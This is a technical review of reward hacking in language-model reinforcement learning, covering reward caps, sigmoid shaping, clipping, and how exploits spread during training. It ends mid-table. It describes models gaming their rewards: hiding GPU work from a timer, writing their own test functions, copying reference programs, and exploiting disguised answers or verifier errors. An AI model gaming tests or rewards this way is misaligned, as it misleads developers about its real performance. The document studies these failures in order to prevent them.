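The 2024 measurements by Kwa and colleagues mostly suggested that rewards have light tails. They tested a small reward model based on Pythia-1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. Rewards looked roughly normal for the small model on random tokens and for Starling on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's rewards on random tokens were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one scored only 1.9 points above average, and Llama was very unlikely to write it. Producing it in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by only 0.02.

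Later measurements on ordinary responses agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) used Skywork-Reward-V2 to score 5,000 samples for each of two partial solutions to a mathematics problem, and the upper tails closely followed a truncated normal distribution. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports that tails ranged from light to heavy across 500 prompts, but it uses "heavy" differently, to mean that many responses score close to the maximum possible reward.

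Such estimates are easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, points out that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable. Zhou's tests used toxicity scores instead of rewards. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to change the tail index, which measures how heavy the tail is, by 0.28, but the difference was only 0.009 with 30,000 prompts.

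A more basic problem is that we can learn little from ordinary responses about exploits that a model discovers only during training. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to attack a Skywork reward model with arbitrary token sequences. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than normal. The Skywork reward kept rising, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell.

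Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of the tail directly. They raised a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping their signs. This stretches the tail, whereas a cap compresses it, but leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model, which stood in for the true reward, rose and then collapsed. Stretching the rewards was therefore enough to cause reward hacking.

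### What a cap guarantees

The effect of a cap follows from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, on which DPO also rests:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's responses. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, e^(r/β) is at most e^(1/β) and Z is at least 1, so

π(y|x) ≤ e^(1/β) · π₀(y|x)

No response can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. If the reference model produces an exploit once in a million responses, a β of 0.1 gives a factor of about 22,000, so the exploit can make up at most about 2% of responses. At β = 0.05 the factor is about 485 million, so the bound no longer limits the exploit. In the worst case, where the exploit scores 1 and everything else scores 0, it makes up 99.8% of responses at β = 0.05 and half of them at β ≈ 0.072. A modest reduction in β can therefore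 remove the protection.

The same bound applies to the total probability of all exploits. A thousand exploits, each with a probability of one in a million, make up 0.1% of the reference model's responses. At β = 0.1, their share could grow to 96%.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the general version, in which rewards lie between 0 and B and the factor is e^(B/β). It also proves that the KL divergence from the reference model is at most of order B/β. Halving the cap therefore tightens these bounds as much as doubling β does.

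A cap also prevents the large rise in average reward that heavy tails allow at a small KL divergence. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of K can raise the average reward by at most √(K/2) (Pinsker's inequality). The divergence of 0.013 that earlier allowed a rise of 1.5 now allows at most 0.08.

The protection is even stronger when good responses also reach the cap. Suppose one in ten of the reference model's responses reaches it legitimately and one in a million reaches it through an exploit. Both probabilities change by the same factor, so the exploit remains 100,000 times rarer than the good responses at any β. Without the cap, if the exploit scored higher than the good responses, its odds relative to them would grow exponentially with the difference in score.

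Another option is to change the penalty instead of the reward. Zhang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily. At order 2, the best model weights each response in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a threshold, rather than exponentially in the reward. With the stretched rewards, the stronger reward model's score then rose and levelled off instead of collapsing.

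### Ceilings and sigmoids in PPO

Fu, Zhao and colleagues ran the most direct experiments in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025, revised 2026). They fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on the preferred responses from the UltraFeedback dataset, then trained it with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. Their reward model agreed with the preference labels on about 70% of test pairs. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the model's responses from before and after PPO. The win rate is how often it preferred the later ones, so 50% means no change.

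The first method was to cap the reward at a fixed ceiling, such as 5. Lower ceilings reduced the proxy reward and raised the win rate. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect.

The table compares several rules for reshaping the reward after one pass through the prompts. The length-controlled win rate comes from the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark and adjusts for judges' preference for longer answers. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

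| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before PPO | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped reward | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardised with running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one running standard deviation either side of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
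| Scaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The centred sigmoid, which Fu and colleagues call Preference as Reward, is their own proposal. It replaces the reward with

σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward of a response that the reference model wrote to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that the reward model assigns to preferring the new response over the reference response. By default they average it over ten reference responses, but one worked about as well.

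The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where training starts, and flattens as the response's reward rises. Centring matters because an uncentred reward may start on a flat part of the curve, and the centred versions achieved higher win rates. Training with a sigmoid shifted to the right, which rises slowly at first and then abruptly, was slow and later led to reward hacking.

The reward model's preference for the new responses also stopped tracking the judge's verdicts well once it exceeded about 0.8. At that point, the centred sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope, so it continues to reward higher scores. Like Huber's psi function, it levels off without falling back to zero, so an exploit still receives a higher reward than an ordinary good response.

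When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass, the win rate declined under min-max scaling but stayed high under the centred sigmoid. They acknowledge that their method does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, so developers do not have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

The sigmoid presumably helped by slowing the model's progress towards the optimum, since the e^(1/β) bound is too loose to explain these results. The KL coefficient β in the comparison was 0.005, so the bound is a factor of e^200, or about 10^87. At the optimum for that coefficient, even the sigmoid would favour exploits. An exploit with a centred reward of 10 has a sigmoid reward of 0.99995, and a good response with a centred reward of 2 has 0.88. That gap would multiply the odds of the exploit over the good response by about 20 billion.

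Fu and colleagues offer a different explanation based on the critic, the network PPO uses to predict rewards. The critic learns by minimising squared errors, so a single large reward can pull its predictions, just as an outlier can pull a mean. Bounded rewards limit that pull, and the critic's loss was steadier with the sigmoid.

The log-sigmoid results fit this explanation. This rule, which Wang, Nagpal and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses log σ(r − q), where q is the 85th percentile of a normal distribution fitted to the reference responses' rewards. It has an upper limit of zero but no lower limit. At 3 points above each rule's centre, the log-sigmoid's slope is 0.047, close to the sigmoid's 0.045. At 3 points below, the log-sigmoid's slope is 0.95 and the sigmoid's is still 0.045, so very bad responses can still produce very large errors in the critic under the log-sigmoid. But the two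 rules have different centres, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the lower limit.

### Smaller gains under GRPO

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison between unshaped rewards and the centred sigmoid on the HH-RLHF dialogues, with four base models and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO with unshaped rewards, three of the four models eventually hacked the reward. Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero. Llama3.1-8B's also collapsed, but it stayed above 60% with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with or without shaping. Two of the paper's authors also judged 200 pairs of responses from a run with the sigmoid. Their judgments gave win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from GPT-5-nano.

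GRPO, which has no critic, benefited less. Gemma2-2B stayed stable with either reward, and Gemma2-9B showed mild reward hacking with both. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate with the unshaped reward fell from about 68% to 52%, while the run with the sigmoid reward ended near 62%. DPO reached about 74% on the same model. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the unshaped reward did slightly better, with 84% against 81%.

The absence of a critic is one possible reason. Another is that GRPO's normalisation already bounds every advantage and partly undoes the sigmoid. Suppose five responses have centred rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Without shaping, the highest-scoring response has an advantage of 1.41. The sigmoid compresses the rewards into the range from 0.73 to 0.99, but dividing by their small standard deviation spreads them out again, so the same response still has an advantage of 0.88. A fixed ceiling of 1 on the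 centred rewards would make all five equal and reduce their advantages to zero. Fixed ceilings may therefore suit GRPO better than sigmoids, but Fu and colleagues tested their ceilings only with PPO.

### Why did clipping to a running average fail?

Robust statistics suggests that the clip failed because its limits move with the rewards it should restrain. The rule restricts each reward to the range from μ − s to μ + s, where μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation. If the model learns to raise all its scores by 5 points, μ eventually rises by 5 as well, and so does the upper limit.

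Exploits also widen the range while they are still rare. Suppose a share e of responses are exploits that score D points above the rest, and ignore the variation among the other responses. Measured from the ordinary reward, the upper limit is then

μ + s = D · (e + √(e(1 − e)))

When 1% of responses are exploits, each exploit keeps 11% of its reward lead after clipping. That share rises to 40% when 10% of responses are exploits, and to 100% when half are. The clipping limit grows in proportion to this lead, so a more extreme exploit always gets a higher reward. The centred sigmoid avoids this problem because its reference responses come from a frozen model and its maximum is always 1.

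This explanation is a hypothesis that Fu and colleagues did not test, but some of their results support it. Fixed ceilings helped, and standardising with the same running statistics failed as badly as clipping did. Overly tight limits that kept the model from learning anything also don't seem to explain the clip's failure. Such a model would have stayed near a win rate of 50%, but this one wrote responses more than three times as long and lost every comparison.

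Min-max scaling is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because it reached 67% even though its minimum and maximum also change during training. One difference is that min-max scaling divides rewards by their range, whereas clipping to a running range does not shrink the differences within it. If rewards span 20 points, min-max scaling shrinks every difference between them by a factor of 20. This strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward as much as raising its coefficient from 0.005 to 0.1, a level that reduced reward hacking in the ceiling experiments. An extreme score widens the range and strengthens the penalty further.

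Developers could test this hypothesis by repeating the failed run with the same rule and width, but calculating μ and s once from the starting model's responses and then freezing them. If moving limits caused the failure, the win rate should stay well above zero with the frozen clip. If the win rate still fell to zero, something else would have to be the cause, such as the width or the lower limit. In another run, developers could multiply the unshaped reward by a constant that matches the average shrinkage under min-max scaling. This would show how much of that method's success comes from a stronger KL penalty.

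### No reward for improvement above the cap

A ceiling of 5 gives the same reward to responses that would otherwise score 6 and 9, even if the second really is much better. The KL penalty then favours whichever response the reference model was more likely to write. A lower ceiling blocks more exploits but also ends real improvement sooner, and no ceiling affects exploits that score below it. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system that would ignore the size of large gains and losses if developers clipped its profits.

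A reward that is flat at the top can still produce a high average true reward. Wang and colleagues asked which reward between 0 and B gives the highest average true reward at the KL-penalised optimum, assuming that the learned reward model is accurate. The best choice gives B to every response above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The best threshold equals the average true reward of the resulting model, so it must be recalculated for each prompt and each value of B/β. Such a reward moves the model away from below-average responses as strongly as the cap allows, but it does not train the model to prefer an excellent response to one just above the threshold.

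Capping does less harm when it applies only to a secondary reward. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) adds a capped bonus for varied solutions, grants it only to correct answers, and leaves the main reward for correctness uncapped. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar limit on rewards for individual reasoning steps, which models can otherwise exploit by repeating themselves. The level of that cap matters. If each step can still receive up to 0.5, twenty repetitive steps can add up to 10, so the incentive to pad disappears only when an extra step adds nothing to the total.

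## Which way does clipping bias training when some large rewards are genuine?

Clipping reduces the influence of the responses that earn the largest rewards. This steers training toward honest behaviour if most of those responses are exploits, but toward exploits if most are genuine successes.

### The push on each kind of response

Suppose a model's responses to a prompt fall into a few classes, and every response in class k has the reward r_k. If the baseline is zero and the algorithm applies a psi function to each reward, the class contributes to the average gradient in proportion to

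push = p_k · ψ(r_k)

where p_k is the probability that the model writes a response from that class. Without a limit, ψ(r) is just r.

Two constructed cases show that the same limit can have opposite effects. In the extreme-exploit case, genuine successes have probability 0.04 and reward 4, exploits have probability 0.01 and reward 12, and all other responses have zero reward. Multiplying probability by reward gives a push of 0.16 for genuine successes and 0.12 for exploits. Clipping rewards at 3 reduces these to 0.12 and 0.03, which raises the genuine share of the total from 57% to 80%.

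In the extreme-success case, genuine successes have a probability of 0.02 and a reward of 10, while exploits have a probability of 0.10 and a reward of 3. Multiplying probability by reward gives a push of 0.20 for genuine successes and 0.30 for exploits. Clipping at 3 reduces the genuine push to 0.06 and leaves the exploit push unchanged, so the genuine share of the total falls from 40% to 17%.

The direction of this change doesn't depend on how common each class is. If a class's reward r exceeds the limit c, clipping multiplies its push by c/r, so it always weakens the class with the larger reward by a larger fraction. With extreme exploits, a limit of 4 raises the genuine share to 80% without weakening genuine successes. Lower limits shrink both pushes by the same proportion, so the share stays at 80%. With extreme successes, every limit below 10 lowers the genuine share.

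Most algorithms subtract the mean reward, which changes the push to

push = p_k · (ψ(r_k) − b), with b = Σ p_j · ψ(r_j)

If the model chooses among the classes with a softmax, which turns one score per class into probabilities, the push on class k is exactly the gradient on its score. The log odds between two classes then change at a rate equal to the difference between their pushes. With extreme exploits, clipping at 3 lowers the push on genuine successes from 0.149 to 0.114 and the push on exploits from 0.117 to 0.029. With extreme successes, it lowers the push on genuine successes from 0.190 to 0.053 but raises the push on exploits from 0.250 to 0.264, because the limit lowers the baseline from 0.50 to 0.36.

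The effect can be much larger by the end of training, because the KL-penalised optimum weights each class's initial probability by e^(r/β), with β = 2 in these examples. When the exploits have the extreme rewards, training without clipping takes the model from four genuine successes per exploit to about 14 exploits per genuine success. Clipping at 3 gives both classes the same reward, so the ratio stays at four genuine successes per exploit. When the genuine successes have the extreme rewards, training without clipping takes the model from five exploits per genuine success to 6.6 genuine successes per exploit, while clipping keeps the ratio at five exploits per genuine success.

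### Trimming, redescending rules and one-sided limits

The next table applies other rules to the same two cases, with a baseline of zero. Trimming drops the 1% of responses with the highest rewards. The redescending rule is Tukey's biweight with a limit of 8, so rewards above 8 have no influence. Each pair of numbers gives the push on genuine successes, then on exploits.

| Rule | Extreme exploits: pushes | Genuine share | Extreme successes: pushes | Genuine share |
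|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.16, 0.12 | 57% | 0.20, 0.30 | 40% |
| Clip at −3 and 3 | 0.12, 0.03 | 80% | 0.06, 0.30 | 17% |
| Trim the top 1% | 0.16, 0 | 100% | 0.10, 0.30 | 25% |
| Biweight, limit 8 | 0.09, 0 | 100% | 0, 0.22 | 0% |
| Limit positive rewards only, at 3 | 0.12, 0.03 | 80% | 0.06, 0.30 | 17% |
| Limit negative rewards only, at −3 | 0.16, 0.12 | 57% | 0.20, 0.30 | 40% |

The biweight completely removes whichever group has the extreme rewards, whether exploits or genuine successes. Trimming works perfectly on extreme exploits only because they make up exactly 1% of responses, which matches the fraction trimmed. Trimming the top 5% would discard the genuine successes too.

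A limit on negative rewards does nothing in these cases because no reward is negative. It matters if we reverse the signs. Suppose real failures have a probability of 0.04 and a reward of −4, while the scorer wrongly gives −12 to good responses with a probability of 0.01. A lower limit of −3 reduces the push against real failures from 0.16 to 0.12, and the push against good responses from 0.12 to 0.03. If the extreme penalties instead go to real disasters, with a probability of 0.02 and a reward of −10, the same limit reduces the push against them from 0.20 to 0.06. A one-sided limit therefore makes sense when developers trust the scores in one tail more than in the other.

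### A one-sided limit on failed agent runs

Low scores are hard to trust when an agent fails partway through a task, because its early steps may have been sound. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSearch-VL*, trained agents to answer questions about images by searching the web and using image tools. A run counts as failed after three tool errors in a row. The algorithm ignores everything the agent wrote after the failure and replaces the run's GRPO advantage, A, with

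max(A, 0)

Training can therefore reinforce a failed run but never discourage it. Reinforcement is rare because the reward is a formatting score multiplied by the sum of 0.8 for a correct answer and up to 0.2 for good search queries. A run that fails before answering can get a reward of at most 0.2. If four of 16 runs answer correctly with perfect formatting, the group's average is at least 0.2, and no failed run can exceed it.

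In 10,000 groups of 16 runs, 47,978 runs (30%) failed. Of these, 91.8% had negative advantages, averaging −0.68, which the rule set to zero. The other 8.2% kept their positive advantages, which averaged 0.57. The rule therefore raised the average advantage of a failed run from −0.58 to 0.05, and the average over all runs from zero to about 0.19.

Adding 0.19 to every run's advantage would not change the expected gradient, but here only failed runs get the increase. A run with an advantage of zero is 0.19 below the new average, so training still makes it less likely, but only a little more than a quarter as strongly as it originally did.

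Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias but argue that it is benign because it comes mainly from failed runs that began well. This contradicts their formula, in which the bias equals the total of the negative advantages that the rule removes and so comes entirely from the 91.8% of failed runs with low scores. The early steps of those runs may still have been sound, but we can't tell from the scores.

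The benchmark results suggest that many of the removed penalties were undeserved. Average accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks was 67.6% with ordinary GRPO, 67.7% when the algorithm discarded failed runs entirely, 69.1% when it ignored only the text after each failure, and 71.8% when it also applied the one-sided limit. The same model's scores in the paper's main results average 71.1%, which would reduce the limit's contribution from 2.7 points to 2.0. The paper gives no error bars because repeated runs would have cost too much.

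*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which one-sided limits did worse. Agents performed simulated household tasks and received credit for each step according to how it changed their progress toward milestones. Training collapsed when only gains or only losses counted, but not when both did.

One possible reason is that a one-sided limit can create an exploit. If a step forward earns 1 and undoing it earns −1, an agent gains nothing by repeating the two, but if undoing it earns 0, every repetition earns 1. The paper's final method also clips credit, but its agents didn't learn to exploit this. Loops occurred in only 1.2% to 1.5% of runs, and clipping removed slightly more credit than it added.

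### Genuine and false speedups

Exploits and genuine successes can both earn extreme rewards in the same training run. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to make programs for graphics processors run faster and used the speedup as the reward. At first, 82 of its 250 programs moved work to where the timer did not measure it, which produced a false overall speedup of 18 times. The model also discovered that one task didn't need a full matrix multiplication, which made that program 64 times faster. A cap between 18 and 64 would have reduced the reward for this real improvement and left the reward for the typical false one unchanged.

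Li and colleagues dealt with noisy timings by timing each program repeatedly and taking the median of means over seven groups of results. This protects against an occasional bad measurement, but not against an exploit that produces the same false speedup every time. To stop the exploit, they had to change the timer to wait for all the work to finish.

They also had another model inspect programs whose rewards jumped sharply, and they clipped standardised rewards at 1.5 in either direction, "whether legitimate or not". These measures missed an exploit that outside users found, which postponed the computation until after the timer had stopped. In the final results, the median speedup was 1.42 times, the mean 3.12 and the maximum 120. A few very large speedups therefore account for much of the mean, and a tight cap would give the model little extra reward for finding more of them.

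A cap biases training less when genuine successes rarely reach it. In *AMDKernelVault* (2026), the performance reward for a speedup of s is 0.375 · (log₂ s)², capped at 1.5, which a speedup of 4 reaches. Typical speedups during training were well below 4, and the results depended little on the exact cap. *CUDA Agent* (2026) reports that fixed rewards for reaching performance milestones produced faster programs than rewarding the raw speedup, while the rate of correct programs was similar.

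The model's ability also affects which responses earn the highest rewards. According to *Kevin* (2025), a small model trained on a similar task often copied the reference program instead of writing a faster one. When the model couldn't write a correct program of its own, these copies were probably the only responses with a positive reward, so GRPO's normalisation reinforced them strongly. Switching to a stronger model reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

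### Were the clipped tokens and filtered pairs good?

Ratio clipping often removes useful tokens, as MiniMax found with words such as "Wait". *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists "Since" and "Instead" among the tokens that clipping most often affected in successful responses, and *DLER* (2025) reports a similar pattern. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) shows that clipping some groups of tokens more often than others can change which group dominates the update, much as the limit of 3 above changed the balance between genuine successes and exploits.

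Researchers disagree about whether rare tokens should have less influence. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that they account for most of the gradient and are essential to the improvement in reasoning. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) makes the same observation about gradients but argues that rare tokens suppress the contribution of common ones, which matter just as much. In *STAPO*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trace unstable training to about 0.01% of tokens, which are rare and spurious but receive the full reward of the correct responses that contain them.

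These findings are compatible because a rare token in a correct response may be a useful change of direction or an accident, and the algorithm gives it the same advantage in both cases. As a compromise, *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) proposes reducing the credit for rare tokens without removing it. Useful patterns that recur can still accumulate credit, while isolated accidents have little effect.

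An extreme token may also be a warning sign without doing much harm itself. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) examined failed responses containing tokens that had become very unlikely under the current model. Removing only those tokens did not address the main cause of collapse, because most of the harm came from the tokens after them. The current model would hardly ever have written the text leading up to these later tokens, but their own ratios were unremarkable, so a limit on each token's ratio misses them.

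In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), Gao, Li and colleagues tested whether the most difficult preference pairs were mislabelled. They measured difficulty by each pair's DPO loss under models that had not trained on it. Leaving out the most difficult pairs raised win rates by 9% to 16% over ordinary DPO. But flipping the labels of the most difficult 40% did not help, so Gao and colleagues concluded that wrong labels were not the main problem.

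This test can't rule out a large minority of wrong labels, because flipping labels helps only if it corrects more than it spoils. They also ran it on a small, high-quality dataset, but the difficult pairs did more harm on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain wrong labels. Their stronger evidence is that the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger model could evidently learn from pairs that harmed the smaller one, so those pairs were not inherently bad.

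Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, also found that a pair can help one model and harm another. They divided 5,000 pairs into thirds by how well each pair's gradient agreed with the average gradient on separate validation pairs. Further training on the middle third worked best. The third with the least agreement made the model worse, and the third with the most led to overfitting.

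The ranking behind this result measures a gradient's agreement with trusted data, not its length. A long gradient can fall in any of the three groups, so the result doesn't support trimming both ends. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias compared two rankings that use trusted data and found that they largely agreed on the worst pairs but agreed on the best ones hardly more often than chance.

### Why rewards alone cannot settle the direction

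In the extreme-exploit case, 1% of responses have a reward of 12, 4% have a reward of 4 and the rest have a reward of zero. Now suppose that the responses rewarded 12 are the genuine successes and those rewarded 4 are the exploits. The reward distribution is unchanged, including its mean, quantiles and tail weight. A developer therefore can't distinguish the two situations however much reward data they collect, and any rule based only on rewards must treat them identically. But clipping at 3, which raised the genuine share of the push from 57% to 80% in the original case, now lowers it from 43% to 20%.

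*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved a related result about the KL-penalised optimum. It assumed that the true and proxy rewards are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, but allowed the proxy to rank responses wrongly. The KL divergence from the reference model is then the same for every pattern of errors. At β = 0.1 it is 1.30, but the average true reward is 0.90 if the proxy ranks all responses correctly and 0.10 if it ranks them in exactly the reverse order. Monitoring the proxy reward and the KL divergence would not reveal the difference. Errors among the highest-scoring responses matter most, because the top tenth by proxy reward grows to 63% of the trained model's responses.

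Developers therefore need to check the true reward of some responses above the limit. They could sample these responses with probability proportional to the reward the limit would remove from each. With a baseline of zero, the limit shifts the difference between the two pushes in favour of genuine successes if exploits account for more than half of the removed reward. In the extreme-exploit case, a limit of 3 removes 0.09 from exploits and 0.04 from genuine successes, so about 69% of the checked responses would be exploits, compared with none in the extreme-success case.

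If reviewers examine just 20 responses chosen in this way and find no exploits, the developers can be 95% confident that exploits account for less than 14% of the removed reward. This assumes the reviewers recognise exploits when they see them.

Making the proxy reward more accurate for the best responses also reduces the need for a limit. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write grading criteria for each prompt, then refine them by comparing excellent responses. On health questions, models trained with the refined criteria won 34.4% of comparisons against a stronger model, up from 21.7% with the initial criteria. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, so the gain may partly reflect its preferences. But the score on HealthBench, which uses criteria from experts, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

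## Are exploited rewards outliers, and what happens when they become common?

Exploited rewards are outliers only while exploits are rare and score higher than honest responses. Training makes successful exploits more common, and once they are the majority, a robust average is close to their reward and the honest responses become the outliers. Many exploits are never outliers because they earn the same reward as a correct answer.

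Huber's contamination model assumes that a fixed share of the data is bad, as in a DPO dataset. In policy-gradient training, that share can grow, because each update makes highly rewarded responses more likely, including those that the proxy reward overrates. A median protects such a run only while these responses make up less than half of the sample.

### How quickly an exploit spreads

A simple model of training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(ηr) at every step, where r is its reward and η the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. After t steps,

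odds of exploit to honest = initial odds × e^(ηt · (exploit reward − honest reward))

The table shows the step at which exploits first make up more than half of all responses, assuming a reward of 5 for exploits, a reward of 1 for honest responses and η = 0.05.

| Initial share of exploits | No cap | Rewards capped at 2 | Rewards capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 35 | 139 | never |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 70 | 277 | never |

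Making the exploit a thousand times rarer only doubles the time until it takes over. The cap of 2 leaves a quarter of the difference in reward, so it makes the takeover four times slower but doesn't prevent it.

Even a cap that removes the whole reward difference between exploits and honest successes can fail on hard prompts. Suppose most responses fail and earn 0, while honest successes and exploits both earn 1 after capping. Both groups then grow at the expense of the failures, and the ratio between them stays the same. If honest successes start at 1% of responses and exploits at 0.1%, exploits end at 9%. If honest successes start at 0.01% and exploits still start at 0.1%, exploits pass half of all responses after 141 steps and end at 91%.

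In GRPO, capping rewards may not even slow the exploit's spread. If a group contains only two distinct rewards, the exploit's and a lower one, normalisation gives the same advantages whether the exploit earns 5 or is capped at 2.

A rare exploit also has to appear in a sample before training can reinforce it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled GRPO with a verifier, a program that checks answers and makes some mistakes. In their equation, the share p of wrong answers changes at a speed proportional to

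J · p²(1 − p)²/s

where J is the verifier's acceptance rate for correct answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones, and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model that wrote Python programs, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J.

A positive J at the start offers no lasting protection against a systematic exploit, because J can fall as the exploit spreads. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers. Among the wrong answers, 30% use an exploit that always passes, and the rest never pass. J starts at 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. But the exploit has a higher average reward than a correct answer, so under the multiplicative update it eventually displaces both the correct answers and the other wrong ones, and J falls to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1.

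In real training, exploits can spread within a few dozen steps. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems whose prompts contained the answer disguised as a problem number. Exploits made up 92% of responses by step 20. On multiple-choice logic questions, where the exploit was to guess, they reached 78% by step 30, but on programming tasks with a hidden hint, they took 300 steps to reach 81%.

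The initial share of exploits does not reliably predict when they become common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems, most of which let the model pass by writing its own test function. It defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses used an exploit. Some models that started with more exploits reached onset later than models that started with fewer, and onset also varied between repeated runs with identical settings.

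Sampling more responses per prompt made the onset earlier. One reason is that a larger sample is more likely to contain the exploit. If one response in 1,000 uses it, a sample of 16 has a 1.6% chance of including it, and a sample of 64 has a 6.2% chance. Starting with easy problems also led to early onset, perhaps because the hard problems then came late, when few correct answers were left to compete with the exploit.

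Deng and colleagues built a simulator whose update has a multiplicative part, as above, and an additive part that makes exploits more likely on other prompts after one succeeds. They fitted it to ten runs of a small model and predicted the median onset for a larger model with an average error of 11%. Estimating that onset from five runs of the larger model with the actual settings gave an error of 24%. They also used the simulator to help choose four problem orders, which delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four standard orders.

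### When exploits form the majority

Suppose a group of eight responses contains five exploits with a reward of 1 and three honest responses with a reward of 0.6. The mean is 0.85 and the median is 1. Five of the eight rewards equal the median, so the median absolute deviation is zero.

| Baseline and scale | Advantage of each exploit | Advantage of each honest response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, no scaling | 0.15 | −0.25 |
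| Mean, standard deviation (GRPO) | 0.77 | −1.29 |
| Median, no scaling | 0 | −0.4 |
| Median, median absolute deviation plus 0.0001 | 0 | −4,000 |
| Median, bounded distances with κ = 1 | 0 | −1.63 |

The mean already favours the exploits, so the median does not create the problem. Without scaling, the difference between an exploit and an honest response is 0.4 with either baseline. The median does change which responses look abnormal. All of the learning then comes from pushing the honest responses down, and dividing by a scale close to zero makes that push very large.

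A rule that discards rewards far from the median would remove the three honest responses. The five exploits that remain have identical rewards, so the model would learn nothing from the group. A cap at the group's median would not change any reward. A fixed cap of 0.6, set in advance using trusted responses, would make all eight rewards equal and stop training from favouring the exploits.

Some groups reach this point long before exploits make up half of all responses. If each response has a 30% chance of being an exploit, exploits form a majority in 6% of groups of eight. That share rises to 17% when the chance is 40%, and to 59% when it is 60%. Exploits also tend to concentrate on particular prompts, where a robust baseline fails earlier.

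### Exploits shared between prompts

An exploit can also be common in the sense that it works on many prompts. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with a tiny language model, of about 100,000 parameters, that multiplied single-digit numbers. The task had 64 prompts and 100 possible two-digit answers, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. Li and colleagues varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of verifier mistakes constant.

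The hack rate is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over prompts. It started at 0.128. After training, it was 0.025 when every prompt had its own wrong answer and 0.160 when all 64 prompts shared one. True accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second. The 0.160 is an average over ten runs that varied widely, ending between 0.02 and 0.56. Their median was 0.11, which is below the starting value.

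The multiplicative update can't explain these changes, because right and wrong accepted answers have the same reward, with or without a cap. The changes come mostly from parameters that all prompts share. Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer on a share u of prompts, the model is equally likely to give it on every prompt, and the model's answers pass at an average rate V. With V as the baseline, the answer has an advantage of 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where it doesn't. The average push is

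u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

A wrong answer that passes on half of the prompts gets a positive push when the pass rate is 45% and a negative one when it reaches 90%. If the answer passes on every prompt, no prompt pushes it down. Li and colleagues caution that this formula covers only one effect of shared parameters and that the others are about as large. When they gave each prompt its own copy of the network, the link between sharing and the hack rate disappeared.

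The size of the training steps also matters. The table shows the average change in the hack rate with the Adam optimiser.

| Learning rate | Each wrong answer passes on one prompt | One wrong answer passes on all prompts |
|---|---|---|
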